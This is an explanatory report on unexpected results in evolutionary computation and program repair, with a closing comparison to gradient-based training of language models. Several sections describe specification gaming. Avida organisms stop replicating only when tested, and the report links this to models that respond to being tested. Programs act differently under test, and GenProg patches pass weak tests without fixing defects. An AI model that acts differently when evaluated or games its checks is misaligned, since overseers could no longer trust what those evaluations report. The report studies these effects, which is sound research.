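Each organism has its own simulated processor. A parasite's processor runs the host's copying routine and then returns to the parasite's code. If the host is a hyper-parasite, the routine jumps to the hyper-parasite's own reproduction code instead of returning. That code replaces the parasite's location and length, stored in the parasite's processor, with those of the hyper-parasite. From then on, the parasite's processor copies the hyper-parasite. In Ray's runs this drove the parasites to extinction. The remaining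 organisms were closely related, which he thought favoured the social forms.

Several design choices made this possible. If organisms could have run only their own code, the 45-instruction program would have died without offspring. The pattern search let an organism use a neighbour's routine without knowing its address. Ray's language had only 32 instructions and no numbers, so that random changes would break programs less often. When every organism got equal processor time, small organisms had an advantage and small parasites proliferated. When longer organisms got proportionally more time, the population eventually shifted to programs of about 400 to 800 instructions.

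Lehman and colleagues say that Ray expected to spend perhaps years tinkering before anything interesting happened, but complex ecologies appeared the first time Tierra ran without crashing. He had realised that the operating system and instruction set would determine whether relationships such as parasitism could arise, so the speed and variety of the evolution were probably more surprising than parasitism itself. Ray concluded that it is "rather easy to create life", because his first organism, written in his first instruction set, had been enough. But he had designed that instruction set to help programs evolve, so his success is weak evidence about how easily they would evolve in ordinary machine code.

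The emergence of parasites in evolving systems of replicators is less surprising now, and Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg write that it appears to be inevitable. Parasites can also help other organisms survive. Ray put self-copying organisms of 20 sizes together with mutation switched off, and only the eight smallest sizes remained after 30 million instructions. When he added the first parasite, 15 sizes of host remained after 35 million instructions.

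### How EQU evolved

Tierra had no target, so Ray could not compare runs that rewarded an ability with runs that did not. Avida, a later system, makes this comparison possible by giving organisms extra energy when they perform particular calculations. Energy lets an organism execute instructions, so one with more energy runs and reproduces faster.

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) studied EQU, a logic function that compares two 32-bit strings and outputs 1 wherever they agree. The only logic instruction in Avida is nand, which outputs 0 where both inputs are 1, and 1 everywhere else. EQU needs at least five nand operations, more than any other function of one or two inputs. The table shows one way to calculate it, using the short strings A = 1100 and B = 1010. The reward is the factor by which the organism's energy supply increases.

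| Step | Operation | Result | Function | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A nand B | 0111 | NAND | 2 |
| 2 | A nand step 1 | 1011 | OR_N | 4 |
| 3 | B nand step 1 | 1101 | OR_N again | None, because each function counts once |
| 4 | Step 2 nand step 3 | 0110 | XOR | 16 |
| 5 | Step 4 nand step 4 | 1001 | EQU | 32 |

An organism that can't yet finish the calculation can therefore still get energy for three of the four intermediate results. Avida rewarded eight simpler functions in all. An organism that performed all eight would get about a million times as much energy as one of the same length that performed none.

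Lenski and colleagues started 50 populations, each from 3,600 copies of an ancestor that could reproduce but not perform any of these functions. EQU evolved in 23 of them. To find out how much code it needed, the researchers took the first organism in each population that performed EQU and replaced its instructions one at a time with an instruction that did nothing. Between 17 and 43 instructions were necessary, with a median of 28. The shortest program the researchers could write by hand had 19 instructions. The organism with only 17 had partly redundant code, so replacing single instructions didn't reveal everything it used.

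The first organism that performed EQU differed from its parent by a single mutation in 19 populations and by a double mutation in the other four. By then, every line of descent had gone through at least 50 steps of mutation, and the parents performed between four and all eight of the simpler functions. Someone who measured only EQU would have missed this history and seen a sudden gain, like those reported for some language models. In the population the researchers studied most closely, EQU depended on 35 instructions, 22 of which were also needed for simpler functions.

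Some of the steps were harmful. In that population EQU appeared at step 111. Of those 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it, two of them by more than half. One of those two, step 110, destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND. Only two organisms had the resulting genotype, but the next mutation produced EQU. When Lenski and colleagues reversed the harmful mutation in the first organism that performed EQU, EQU disappeared. The mutation just before EQU was harmful in five of the 23 populations, and EQU depended on it in three of those five.

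A search that always discarded the less fit of two candidates would have lost these paths. Searches that reward novelty can keep less fit candidates by design, but in Avida they survived by luck, because a less fit organism sometimes reproduces before a neighbour's offspring replaces it.

The researchers also ran 50 populations in which only EQU earned extra energy. None of them evolved it, although they produced more genotypes on average (21.5 million compared with 12.2 million). In another experiment, one or two of the simpler functions earned nothing, and EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations (34 percent). The rate was 46 percent when every function earned a reward, but the difference could be due to chance. EQU therefore needed some stepping stones but no particular one. The reward for EQU was the same in all these experiments, so nobody could have predicted from that reward alone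 whether it would evolve.

Shared code can also make a feature hard to lose. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in Aevol in which organisms evolved to release a molecule that helped their neighbours. When the researchers increased the penalty for making it, most populations soon lost the genes for it, but some consistently kept them. In those populations the genes often overlapped with essential genes, so a mutation that stopped the cooperation would probably also have damaged something vital.

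Copying errors sometimes supply new material on a larger scale. In another Avida experiment, some populations had genomes of about 50 instructions and others about twice as many. A mutation had added a second copy instruction to the copying loop, so the organism copied two instructions between checks for the end of the genome. With a genome of 51 instructions, for example, it would check after copying 50 and 52 instructions, miss the end, and start copying the genome again. The second pass would end at instruction 102, an even number, so the organism would detect the end and its offspring would have exactly two copies of the genome.

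### The organism that counted its steps

The organism that counted its steps along a trail of nutrients also lived in Avida. *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution*, which analyses this behaviour, calls the step counter "a complete surprise". The researchers had not designed a task that required measuring distance, and counting takes fairly sophisticated computation in Avida.

Stepping off the end of the trail reduced an organism's fitness only slightly, but that was enough to favour an organism that counted, once one had appeared. Its counter stopped after a fixed number of steps, so it presumably would have stopped in the wrong place if the distance it measured had changed. The researchers had not expected counting, so they had not collected the data for a fuller analysis. They planned to study how a more flexible counter might evolve.

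### Organisms that changed their behaviour during a test

Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, wanted to know how organisms cope with high mutation rates. They can adapt by performing rewarded tasks, which makes them replicate faster, or by becoming more robust, so that mutations do less harm. To study robustness separately, Ofria had to stop organisms from replicating faster, which took him three attempts. According to Lehman and colleagues, he paused the system whenever a mutation occurred, tested the mutant in isolation, and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent.

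Replication rates stayed constant at first, then rose because the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the test's fixed inputs. They replicated quickly in the main population, where the inputs were random.

This requires no intention or awareness of the test. Organisms in Avida already read inputs to perform tasks, so a mutation can make some action depend on them. Suppose a mutation stops replication when the organism reads the test's inputs. The mutant passes the test and still replicates almost as fast in the main population, where those inputs rarely occur. If a descendant then acquires a mutation that speeds up replication, it also passes, while any other organism with that mutation is deleted. After many rounds, most of the remaining fast organisms are ones that stop during the test, because the researcher's procedure has removed the others. Researchers have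 a related concern about trained models that respond to being tested.

Randomizing the test's inputs as well helped, but organisms could still pass by only sometimes performing the tasks that sped up replication. A hypothetical example shows why this worked. Suppose a task doubles the replication rate and an organism performs it with probability p. A new mutant passes its single test with probability 1 − p. If it passes and its descendants don't mutate again, their numbers grow by a factor of 1 + p per generation relative to organisms that never perform the task. After ten generations, the expected advantage is (1 − p)(1 + p)¹⁰.

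| Probability of performing the task | Chance of passing the test | Expected descendants after ten generations, relative to organisms that never perform it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 29 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 61 |
| 1 | 0% | 0 |

The mutant risks deletion only once, but its advantage accumulates over the generations. Only an organism that always performed the task would be certain to fail the test. In Ofria's experiment, frequent mutations would have led to more tests and a smaller advantage than this, but the advantage was evidently still large enough for the strategy to succeed.

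With both fixed and random inputs, Ofria was using a short test to predict how an organism would behave elsewhere, and the organism could behave differently there. The method that worked restricted replication directly, by deleting in real time any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. An organism that slowed its replication to avoid deletion would have fewer offspring, which was what Ofria wanted.

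A recent experiment shows how small a cue can be. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, started with random programs of 32 bytes for the Z80, a simple microprocessor. When two programs interact, the system joins them end to end and runs the result, so a program reproduces only if its own code copies it over its partner. Before interacting, each program takes a test in which it has to evaluate a polynomial. A program that fails has a 0.3 chance of interacting. One that passes has this chance:

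p = 1 − C × k / 512

k is the number of instructions the program used during the test, up to 512, and C sets the penalty for using them. If C is 0.7, a program that uses all 512 has a 0.3 chance, no better than one that fails, but a program that stops after 50 has a 0.93 chance.

Programs consistently evolved to stop once they had the answer. In a minority of simulations, they stopped early only in the test. Register D, one of the processor's storage places, held the polynomial's input, a number from 0 to 15, during the test but always held zero during an interaction. These programs stopped if D was not zero, which distinguished the two situations for 15 of the 16 possible inputs. This behavior became more common as the penalty increased, although the correlation over 800 runs was only 0.21.

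Unlike Ofria's organisms, these programs did what the test was meant to measure. They gave the right answer and saved time by skipping steps that mattered only for reproduction. A difference in behaviour between a test and normal operation therefore doesn't by itself show that the test has failed. In Ofria's case, the difference affected the replication rate, which he was trying to measure.

### Robots that evolved misleading signals

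Organisms can also respond to signals from one another. The robots that switched on blue lights beside poison were small and two-wheeled, some real and some simulated. Sara Mitri and her colleagues evolved them in groups. Large red lights marked both food and poison, and a robot could tell food from poison only from close up.

A signal and the response to it are useful only together. The review *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* points out that either one alone may be useless or harmful and can easily disappear before the other evolves. It describes a prominent experiment with the same kind of task, in which groups that could communicate by light performed significantly better.

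How much the robots had in common affected what they signalled. Lehman and colleagues say that under conditions expected to favour altruism, robots evolved to show the others where the food was, for example by lighting up when they reached it. The misleading signals came from competing robots and depended on an honest signal having evolved first, because a blue light at the poison would otherwise have attracted nobody. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots*, another review, explains more generally that selection favours both a robot's own survival and its help to related robots, so the group does better at the researcher's task when individual and group interests are closely aligned.

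The researchers had expected competing robots to keep their lights off. Some still lit up after finding food but then drove behind it, where the others couldn't see the light. This comes from a personal communication, which is weaker evidence than a measured result and doesn't show how often the robots did this.

Selection is enough to explain the misleading signals, as it is with Ofria's organisms. A robot gains when its rivals go to the poison, whether or not its controller represents what they believe. Some animals evolve deceptive signals in the same way.

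### Which settings mattered in recent experiments

Cicala and colleagues tested which settings helped programs solve harder problems. They divided about 524,000 programs into 32 separate populations, each with its own polynomial. When these populations never mixed, they solved nothing harder than linear polynomials, the simplest kind. When programs drew 5 percent of their partners from the whole collection, they solved much harder polynomials, but raising the share to 50 percent made the results worse. When all 524,000 programs worked on one polynomial at a time, they solved at most 15 of the 32.

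Giving partial credit for numerically close answers made no significant difference. This fits the EQU experiment, where organisms earned energy for performing simpler functions in full. A program can output a number close to the right one without containing any code that helps calculate the polynomial.

The order of the problems also mattered. When the researchers gave all the programs the same sequence of polynomials, from easier to harder, the programs did worse on quadratic and cubic problems than they did with a sequence based on the lines of descent from earlier runs. Human judgments of difficulty were a poor guide to which problems were useful stepping stones.

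In these experiments, reproduction had to evolve. The first successful replicators used all 32 bytes to copy themselves, and the number of solved problems fell as they spread. Later replicators needed only a few bytes for copying, which left room for calculation, and they took over even when there were no problems to solve, but more slowly. When the researchers supplied reliable copying, the programs solved more of the harder problems because they didn't need any of their code for copying.

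Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, asked what makes self-replicators appear in the first place. They used programs of 64 bytes in a very small language, which also interact in pairs. Earlier work had noticed replicators only after they took over the population, so it couldn't separate their first appearance from their spread. The new study tested each program directly for the ability to copy itself and compared interaction with drawing programs at random:

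| Source of new programs | Programs tested, on average, to find a self-replicator |
|---|---|
| Interaction between programs | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| As above, with the value 64 also made more common | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because programs copy data between two memory positions that they can set. If the positions are 64 bytes apart, each byte goes to the matching place in the partner program. Interaction was therefore not an especially good way to find self-replicators, and the mix of bytes mattered much more. But a replicator can spread only if programs interact. When the researchers blocked interactions that combined pieces of code in more complex ways, replicators still appeared but did not take over.

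The choice of opponents matters when programs compete directly. In the game Core War, programs share a simulated memory and try to make each other crash. Ray thought such programs probably could not evolve, partly because instructions containing numbers have about 100 billion variants. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, had a language model write the changes instead of making them at random. They first evolved a separate program against each of 294 programs written by people. Together, the evolved programs beat or tied 96 percent of the human-written ones, but the average evolved program beat or tied only 28 percent.

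They then evolved programs in rounds, each new one against the winners of earlier rounds, and the programs did increasingly well against human-written opponents they had not met. Using up to ten past winners instead of only the latest reduced the number of cycles by 77 percent. A cycle is a set of three programs in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. Results got worse, especially in later rounds, without a varied collection of candidates within each round.

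Over successive rounds, programs from 96 separate runs with different starting programs became more alike in which human-written opponents they did well against, but their code remained as varied as before. The trend was weak and visible only across many runs. It suggests that competition can make the general behaviour of evolved programs somewhat predictable even when their code is not.

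## Which features predicted the surprises

The trend among the Core War programs was visible only because the researchers compared 96 runs. Most of the anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues collected are single cases, remembered because they were odd. Sorting the anecdotes can suggest what to look for in an experiment, but testing whether a feature predicts surprises requires other evidence.

### The anecdotes sorted by feature

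The table sorts the 32 anecdotes by what a researcher could in principle have noticed about the experiment before running it. The coding is this report's own and was done with every outcome and explanation already known. Each anecdote appears once, under the feature that contributed most to the surprise. The collection has 27 unnumbered headings, and splitting the four that cover several experiments gives 32 anecdotes. A different split would change some of the counts.

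| Feature | Anecdotes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A score that candidates can earn without doing the task, even if all the software works | Falling creatures; towers and poles that "jumped"; GenProg's repairs; the giant lens; chaotic rock layers | 5 |
| An error in a simulator or other software that candidates can reach | Carbon atoms at one point; twitching swimmers and vibrating soft robots; distant tic-tac-toe moves; the aircraft brake; robots that climbed walls; Q*bert | 6 |
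| A regularity in the test | Alternating food and poison; organisms that stopped replicating during a test; the step counter | 3 |
| A physical or software channel missing from the designers' model | Thompson's tone discriminator; the short multiplexer programs | 2 |
| Unintended solutions that fill much of the search space | Robots that spun toward the light; bloat | 2 |
| Competing organisms | Misleading light signals; parasites in Tierra | 2 |
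| None of these | The gripper forced open by a box; the arm with a dead motor; walking on elbows; the car bred from an alien face; evolved tables and dance music; evolved pictures in an art show; soft robots with opposing muscles; the shrunken fin; doubled genomes; EQU reached through harmful mutations; the link between mutation rate and genome size; cooperation genes that overlapped essential ones | 12 |

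Some of these codes are debatable. The arm with the dead motor was in a faulty simulator, but the fault hindered the arm, so the anecdote is in the last row. The step counter is listed under regularities because it stopped after a fixed number of steps.

If the giant lens counts as an exploit, the collection has 13 exploits, all in the first three rows. Most of this pattern follows from the definition of an exploit, since something in the score, the software or the test must have allowed each one.

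In several of the last 12 cases, people had expected too little. In the 1990s, professional designers told Peter Bentley that a computer could not invent even a table. He rewarded designs that were light, had a flat top and stayed upright under a load, and got several working tables, one of which was still in use nearly two decades later. Evolved pictures won an award at a University of Wyoming student exhibition that accepted only 35.5 percent of submissions. No one could have predicted either result by looking for flaws in the score.

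### What a collection of surprises cannot show

To tell whether a feature predicts surprises, a researcher has to compare how often they happen with it and without it. Suppose 900 of 1,000 projects use a score that candidates can earn without doing the task, and 50 projects produce a surprise, 45 of them among those 900. The feature is present in 90 percent of the surprises, but it doesn't help predict them, because the rate is 5 percent with or without it. The real numbers are unknown. But every physics simulator is an approximation and few test suites are complete, so many projects without surprises must have had the same features.

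The counts in the table are also a poor guide to how common each type of surprise is. Researchers chose which stories to send in, and the organisers kept only about a third of them. They would probably have left out a fifth story about a robot that fell over. The table has more software errors than faulty scores, although Lehman and colleagues think the most common surprise is a score that departs from the researcher's intention.

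They suggest surveying researchers about how often evolution surprises them, which would provide some of the missing numbers but would still depend on self-reports. They also mention measuring experimenters' physiological signals as they work, which would probably be expensive.

Hindsight affects the coding as well as the stories. Anyone who knows how the food experiment turned out will see the alternating order as an obvious weakness. Beforehand, it was one of many details, such as the number of items, the size of the network and the length of a lifetime. A fairer test would remove the outcomes from the descriptions, add experiments where nothing unusual happened, and ask people to predict which ones produced surprises.

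### Changing one feature

Experiments that change one feature and repeat the run are better evidence because they can show that the feature caused the outcome. When Ellefsen's group randomised the order of food and poison, the networks could no longer succeed by eating every other item. EQU evolved in almost half of the populations when simpler functions also earned energy and in none when they did not, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Moving Thompson's circuit to another part of the chip made it slightly worse, which showed that part of its performance depended on that location.

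Some of these comparisons are stronger evidence than others. The EQU experiment had many runs on each side. Most of the repairs to scores and simulators offer only a single before-and-after comparison, and sometimes several things changed at once. Cheney's group made three changes together, so nobody can tell which one stopped the robots from vibrating across the floor.

Even a clean experiment can show only that a particular exploit depended on a particular feature, not how often that feature leads to exploits in other projects.

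### How many of GenProg's repairs were correct

Researchers have measured such rates in program repair. In 2012, GenProg's developers reported that it had repaired 55 of 105 defects in large C programs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) retested the 414 published patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They called a patch plausible if the patched program gave the right output for every input in the original tests, and correct if it removed the defect.

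Only 110 patches were plausible and only five were correct. Their figures make it possible to say how each of the 414 came to be accepted:

| Why the patch was accepted | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A fault in how GenProg ran the tests for the programming language PHP | 167 | 40% |
| Tests for the image library libtiff that checked only whether the program reported success | 137 | 33% |
| The patch gave the right output in every test, but the program was still wrong | 105 | 25% |
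| The patch was correct | 5 | 1% |

The PHP fault included the misread status code that let crashing programs pass. GenProg also used the patched version of PHP to run the test script, which was written in PHP, so a patch could change the software that judged it.

Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 were equivalent to deleting some code or making a function stop early. In a typical case, only one test used the defective feature, so a patch that removed the feature passed every test. One such patch removed a faulty check for oversized numbers in libtiff, which brought back an old security hole that could let an attacker run code remotely. Another left a compression program unable to decompress ordinary files.

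Qi and colleagues also examined the related systems RSRepair, which searches at random, and AE, which searches in a fixed way. They then built their own system, Kali, which could only remove functionality.

| System | Defects attempted | Reported as repaired | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
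| Kali | 105 | Not applicable | 27 | 3 |

RSRepair's 24 defects had all reportedly been repaired by GenProg, so its rates are not comparable with the others. Of the 105 defects, 36 were deliberate changes to what a program did, which a repair system could hardly be expected to reproduce.

Deciding whether a patch is correct takes judgment, but whenever Qi and colleagues judged one of GenProg's plausible patches incorrect, they provided a new test that the patch failed. They also compared the patches with the developers' fixes.

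They then corrected the test software, added the new tests, and reran GenProg wherever it had produced an incorrect patch. GenProg found 13 new patches for two defects, all incorrect. After they added two more tests, it found none. This result is less encouraging than Weimer's stories about the web server and the sorting program, where extra tests led to good repairs.

One likely reason is that GenProg could not construct the right answer. It builds patches by deleting code or copying code from elsewhere in the same program. Another repair system could in principle produce correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but only three of those patches were among the changes GenProg could make. The table of anecdotes has no row for whether the search can reach the intended solution, although this seems to matter a great deal. If it can't, every high score will come from something else, and removing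 the exploits will leave no high-scoring solutions.

### Replies and later studies

GenProg's developers accepted that the old benchmark had problems. On the project's *Experiments* page, they now call it deprecated, discourage its use, and say that a 2015 release "includes important corrections".

That release still counted a patch as a repair if it passed the tests. *The ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs* lists results that add up to 90 GenProg repairs for 185 defects, and 71 of those repairs are in PHP and libtiff. When Qi and colleagues submitted their paper, the new benchmark no longer counted crashes in PHP as passes, but it still ran PHP's tests with the patched version of PHP, and the libtiff tests still checked only whether the program reported success. The release was meant to provide a benchmark and did not examine whether the patches were correct.

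Claire Le Goues, one of GenProg's developers, also helped measure the problem more systematically in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, with Smith, Barr and colleagues. They used faulty programs that students had written for six small assignments. Each assignment had two independent sets of tests, one written by the instructor and one produced mostly by software. GenProg repaired a program using one set, and the researchers judged the result with the other. They gave GenProg a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the instructor's tests and ran it 20 times at each level on each of 778 programs, for a total of 62,240 attempts.

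GenProg found a patch that passed the tests it was given for 59.9 percent of the programs. When it had all of the instructor's tests, the typical patched program passed only 75 percent of the other set of tests. Patches were better when GenProg had more tests, which is direct evidence that weak tests cause some of the failures. But the effect was not large, so the number of tests would not have helped much in predicting the quality of a particular patch.

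Patches based on the instructor's tests were also better than those based on automatically generated tests. If a program already passed most of its tests, GenProg was more likely to break something than to fix it. The students' own corrections also sometimes passed one set of tests and failed the other, and GenProg did no worse. Tests that let wrong answers pass are therefore a problem for people as well as for evolutionary algorithms.

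In *Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects*, Motwani, Soto and colleagues repeated this kind of study on 357 defects from five large Java projects. Four repair systems, including GenProg, each produced patches for 10.6 to 19.0 percent of the defects. Depending on the system, only 13.8 percent to somewhat over 40 percent of the patches passed a full set of independent tests.

Motwani and colleagues also separated the number of tests from their coverage, meaning how much of the code they run. Smith and colleagues had used the number of tests as a stand-in for coverage. More tests led to slightly better patches, as before, but higher coverage went with slightly worse ones, and both effects were extremely small. Tests written by people again led to better patches in most cases, so who wrote the tests may be a more useful warning sign than how much code they cover.

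GenProg's developers looked back on ten years of this research in a conference talk titled *It Does What You Say, Not What You Mean* (Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019).

### Searching for errors on purpose

In Feldt's work on the aircraft brake, evolution found software errors by accident. According to Lehman and colleagues, this experience led to ideas about using evolution deliberately to find bugs and to clarify what a program is supposed to do. Others later recognised this as important early work in search-based software engineering, which applies search algorithms to problems in software development.

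In evolutionary testing, the candidates are inputs to a program, and the score measures how close each input comes to making the program fail. This is the nearest thing to a prediction made in advance, because the tester expects selection to find any error within reach and then runs the search to check.

Whether this beats random testing depends on the score. Suppose a brake program has four whole-number settings from 1 to 100, and its force calculation overflows only if all four are at least 98. In a random test, each setting has a 3 percent chance of being that high. The chance that all four are is 0.03⁴, so random testing takes about 1.2 million tests on average to find the error.

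Now suppose that raising any setting increases the force. A simple evolutionary search changes one randomly chosen setting to a random value and keeps the change unless the force falls. Once a setting reaches 98, it never drops below that. If all four settings start too low, this search finds the error in about 280 tests on average. But if the score records only whether an overflow happened, every failed attempt gets the same score, and the search takes about as long as random testing.

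GenProg often had this second kind of score. Most of the 105 defects caused only one test to fail, so no partial repair could score between the original program and a patch that passed every test. Qi and colleagues point out that evolution can then do little better than random search. RSRepair's developers reported that their random search found patches faster and in fewer trials than GenProg.

In the student programs, random search succeeded in 31.1 percent of attempts and GenProg in 25.9 percent, but GenProg patched slightly more of the programs at least once (59.9 percent against 57.1 percent). These results suggest that selection adds little when the score can't distinguish a near miss from a complete failure. They come from repairing programs, so they don't establish how well evolutionary testing performs.

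Evolutionary testing is also weak evidence of how often ordinary experiments go wrong. A tester rewards failure directly, whereas Feldt was rewarding safe landings and got the overflow because it happened to raise the score. When evolutionary testing finds an error, it shows that some search can reach it, but a search with another goal might not.

### Some exploit or a particular one

A researcher can predict that an evolutionary algorithm will find some exploit, or predict which one it will find. The first prediction is usually right in program repair. On GenProg's benchmark, 18 defects had plausible patches, and for 16 of them every plausible patch was wrong. In the Java study, most patches from every system failed at least one independent test.

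No comparable rate exists for robots, circuits or artificial life. Exploits are not inevitable even where a rate exists, since only one of the three Q*bert runs seems to have found the bug. Confidence in the general prediction should therefore depend on how weak the evaluator is and whether the search can reach the intended solution.

Predicting the type of exploit is harder but sometimes possible. The best example is Kali, a repair system that only removes functionality. Qi and colleagues had noticed that GenProg's patches mostly did the same, so they expected Kali to perform at least as well. Kali found plausible patches for all 18 defects that GenProg had plausibly patched, and for nine more. This was only a modest test, since it used the same set of defects and the other two systems had already found plausible patches for seven of those nine. Still, the reasoning could apply to any repair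 system whose tests don't use every feature, because deleting a feature is usually easier than correcting it.

The exact exploit is much harder to foresee. Krcah and the physicists with the carbon model each fixed one fault and then met another exploit they had not expected. In both cases, the earlier failure showed which part of the evaluator was weak, but not how evolution would exploit it next.

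A researcher can prepare for an exploit without foreseeing its exact form. Lehman and colleagues recommend looking at each design decision as an adversary would. Independent tests, kept out of the score, can catch a bad repair that nobody foresaw, as long as they use the feature that the repair damaged.

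## How gradient training differs from evolution

An independent test can catch a bad solution whichever method produced it. Predicting what a method will produce is harder, and nearly all of the evidence so far comes from evolutionary algorithms. Whether the lessons apply to gradient descent depends on what the two methods have in common.

### Three ways to learn from a score

In supervised training, the developer supplies inputs together with the right outputs. A language model, for example, reads some text and gives every possible next word a probability. If the right word gets probability p, the usual loss is −log p, which is 0.69 when p is 50 percent and 4.6 when p is 1 percent. A small change in a parameter changes p slightly, so the training software can calculate the slope of the loss for every parameter. It then moves all of them a little way downhill:

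new θ = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the list of parameters, L is the loss, ∇L is the list of slopes, and η is a small number that sets the length of the step.

Gradient training requires a differentiable loss, meaning one with a slope. GenProg's score, the number of tests a program passes, has no useful slope because most tiny changes don't affect the score and a few make it jump.

Reinforcement learning gets around this by using the slope of a probability instead of the slope of the score. The model draws an output y at random, and a test, simulator or judge returns a reward R. The simplest update is:

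new θ = θ + ηR∇log π(y)

π(y) is the probability that the model gave to y. The formula never uses the slope of R, which is why the reward can be any number.

*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares evolution strategies with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of gradient training for language models. GRPO draws a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one of eight answers earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the successful answer gets a weight of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. These weights are the same whether the successful answer was correct or exploited a faulty test.

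If all eight answers to a question fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question. An exploit therefore has to appear in the samples before GRPO can reinforce it, just as a mutation has to produce an exploit before evolution can select it. If one answer in 1,000 contains the exploit, about 0.8 percent of groups of eight will include it.

Evolution strategies also need only a score, but they vary the parameters instead of the outputs. The form that *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) made popular estimates a direction of improvement like this:

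g = (1/nσ) Σ F(θ + σε)ε

The algorithm makes n copies of the model. For each copy, it draws a list ε of random numbers, one per parameter, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It multiplies these numbers by σ, which sets the size of the perturbation, and adds the results to the copy's parameters. F is the copy's score, and Σ sums the results over all n copies. The algorithm then discards the copies and moves the original parameters by αg, where α sets the length of the step.

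For example, suppose a model has one parameter, θ = 2, and its score is 3θ. If σ is 0.5 and the two random draws are +1 and −1, the copies score 7.5 and 4.5. The formula gives (7.5 − 4.5)/(2 × 0.5) = 3, which is the true slope.

Unlike an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, an evolution strategy of this kind never keeps a candidate, only the weighted average of the directions it tried.

### Climbing a smoothed score

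For curved scores, the estimate generally differs from the true slope, even with unlimited copies. As Ba and colleagues explain, its average is the slope of a smoothed score:

F_σ(θ) = the average of F(θ + σε) over all random draws of ε

The smoothed score is the average score of the copies around θ. Suppose a program passes its only test if θ is above 0, and θ is −0.2. The slope of the original score is zero, so gradient descent can't make progress. But with σ = 0.5, about 34 percent of the copies pass, and this share grows as θ increases, so the smoothed score has a slope in the right direction.

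Smoothing also changes which solutions look best. Suppose the score has two bell-shaped peaks that are far apart, one narrow and high, the other broad and slightly lower. If a peak has height h and its width w is measured as a standard deviation, its height after smoothing is:

h × w / √(w² + σ²)

| σ | Peak of height 1 and width 0.1 | Peak of height 0.8 and width 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
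| 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.72 |

Above a σ of about 0.076, the broad peak is higher than the narrow one. The effect grows with the number of parameters. With ten parameters, the same widths in every direction and σ = 0.5, the broad peak still has a height of 0.26, while the narrow one has a height of less than a ten-millionth.

*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) compares an evolution strategy with gradient following on simple two-parameter landscapes. One landscape was a ring of high scores around a hole where the score was zero. Gradient following stopped at the edge of the hole. With a σ of 0.16, the evolution strategy settled in the middle of the hole, because most of its perturbed copies landed on the ring. In another landscape, the evolution strategy crossed a flat gap because some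 copies landed on the far side, but it stayed put when there was nothing to gain beyond the gap.

They then compared controllers for a simulated humanoid robot, each a network with about 167,000 weights. An evolution strategy, a genetic algorithm and TRPO, a gradient-based reinforcement learning method, each produced ten controllers with a score of about 6,000. The researchers perturbed every controller 1,000 times and divided the median score of the perturbed versions by the original score.

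When their parameters were randomly perturbed, the evolution strategy's controllers kept significantly more of their performance than the others. TRPO, the gradient method, ranked between the two evolutionary methods. Its controllers were more robust than the genetic algorithm's, although TRPO had never perturbed its parameters at random. The genetic algorithm had needed mutations about nine times smaller than the evolution strategy's perturbations, because larger ones too rarely preserved or improved performance.

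A preference for broad peaks should protect against exploits that need precise parameters. It would not protect against Krcah's falling poles, since a slightly different pole also falls over. It can also fail against a rare exploit with a huge reward. Under the formula above, an exploit worth a million points that works for 2 percent of the copies adds 20,000 points to the average score, more than the second Q*bert run's average of 16,673. The player that found the Q*bert bug came from an evolution strategy, though one that ranked its copies and averaged only the best 50.

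### Gradient descent and the volume of solutions

In evolution, solutions that many genotypes produce tend to appear first, and these are often simple. Gradient descent could in principle avoid this bias, because it follows a slope instead of relying on random mutation to find a solution.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which calculates each step from a small batch of the training data, behaves like a Bayesian sampler. They trained networks on tasks with two possible labels, such as sorting images into two groups, and stopped when a network labelled every training example correctly. Networks that give the same labels to the training examples can still label new ones differently, so the researchers defined a network's function by the labels it gave to a separate test set. For 100 test images, there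 are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions.

They compared two probabilities for each function:

- the chance that training ends with that function, which they estimated by training between 10,000 and a million networks
- the chance that a network with random parameters computes that function, given that it labels the training examples correctly

Sampling random networks until enough fit the training data would take far too long, so the researchers estimated the second probability with Gaussian processes. These describe random networks mathematically, and the description becomes exact as the networks become infinitely wide.

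The two probabilities were closely correlated across several network types, datasets and variants of gradient descent. The second probability varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude between functions. The most probable functions were simple and made few errors on the test set, and gradient descent mostly found this same small group. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the preference for simple functions comes mainly from how parameters produce functions and less from gradient descent itself. Changing the optimizer or the batch size made small but measurable differences.

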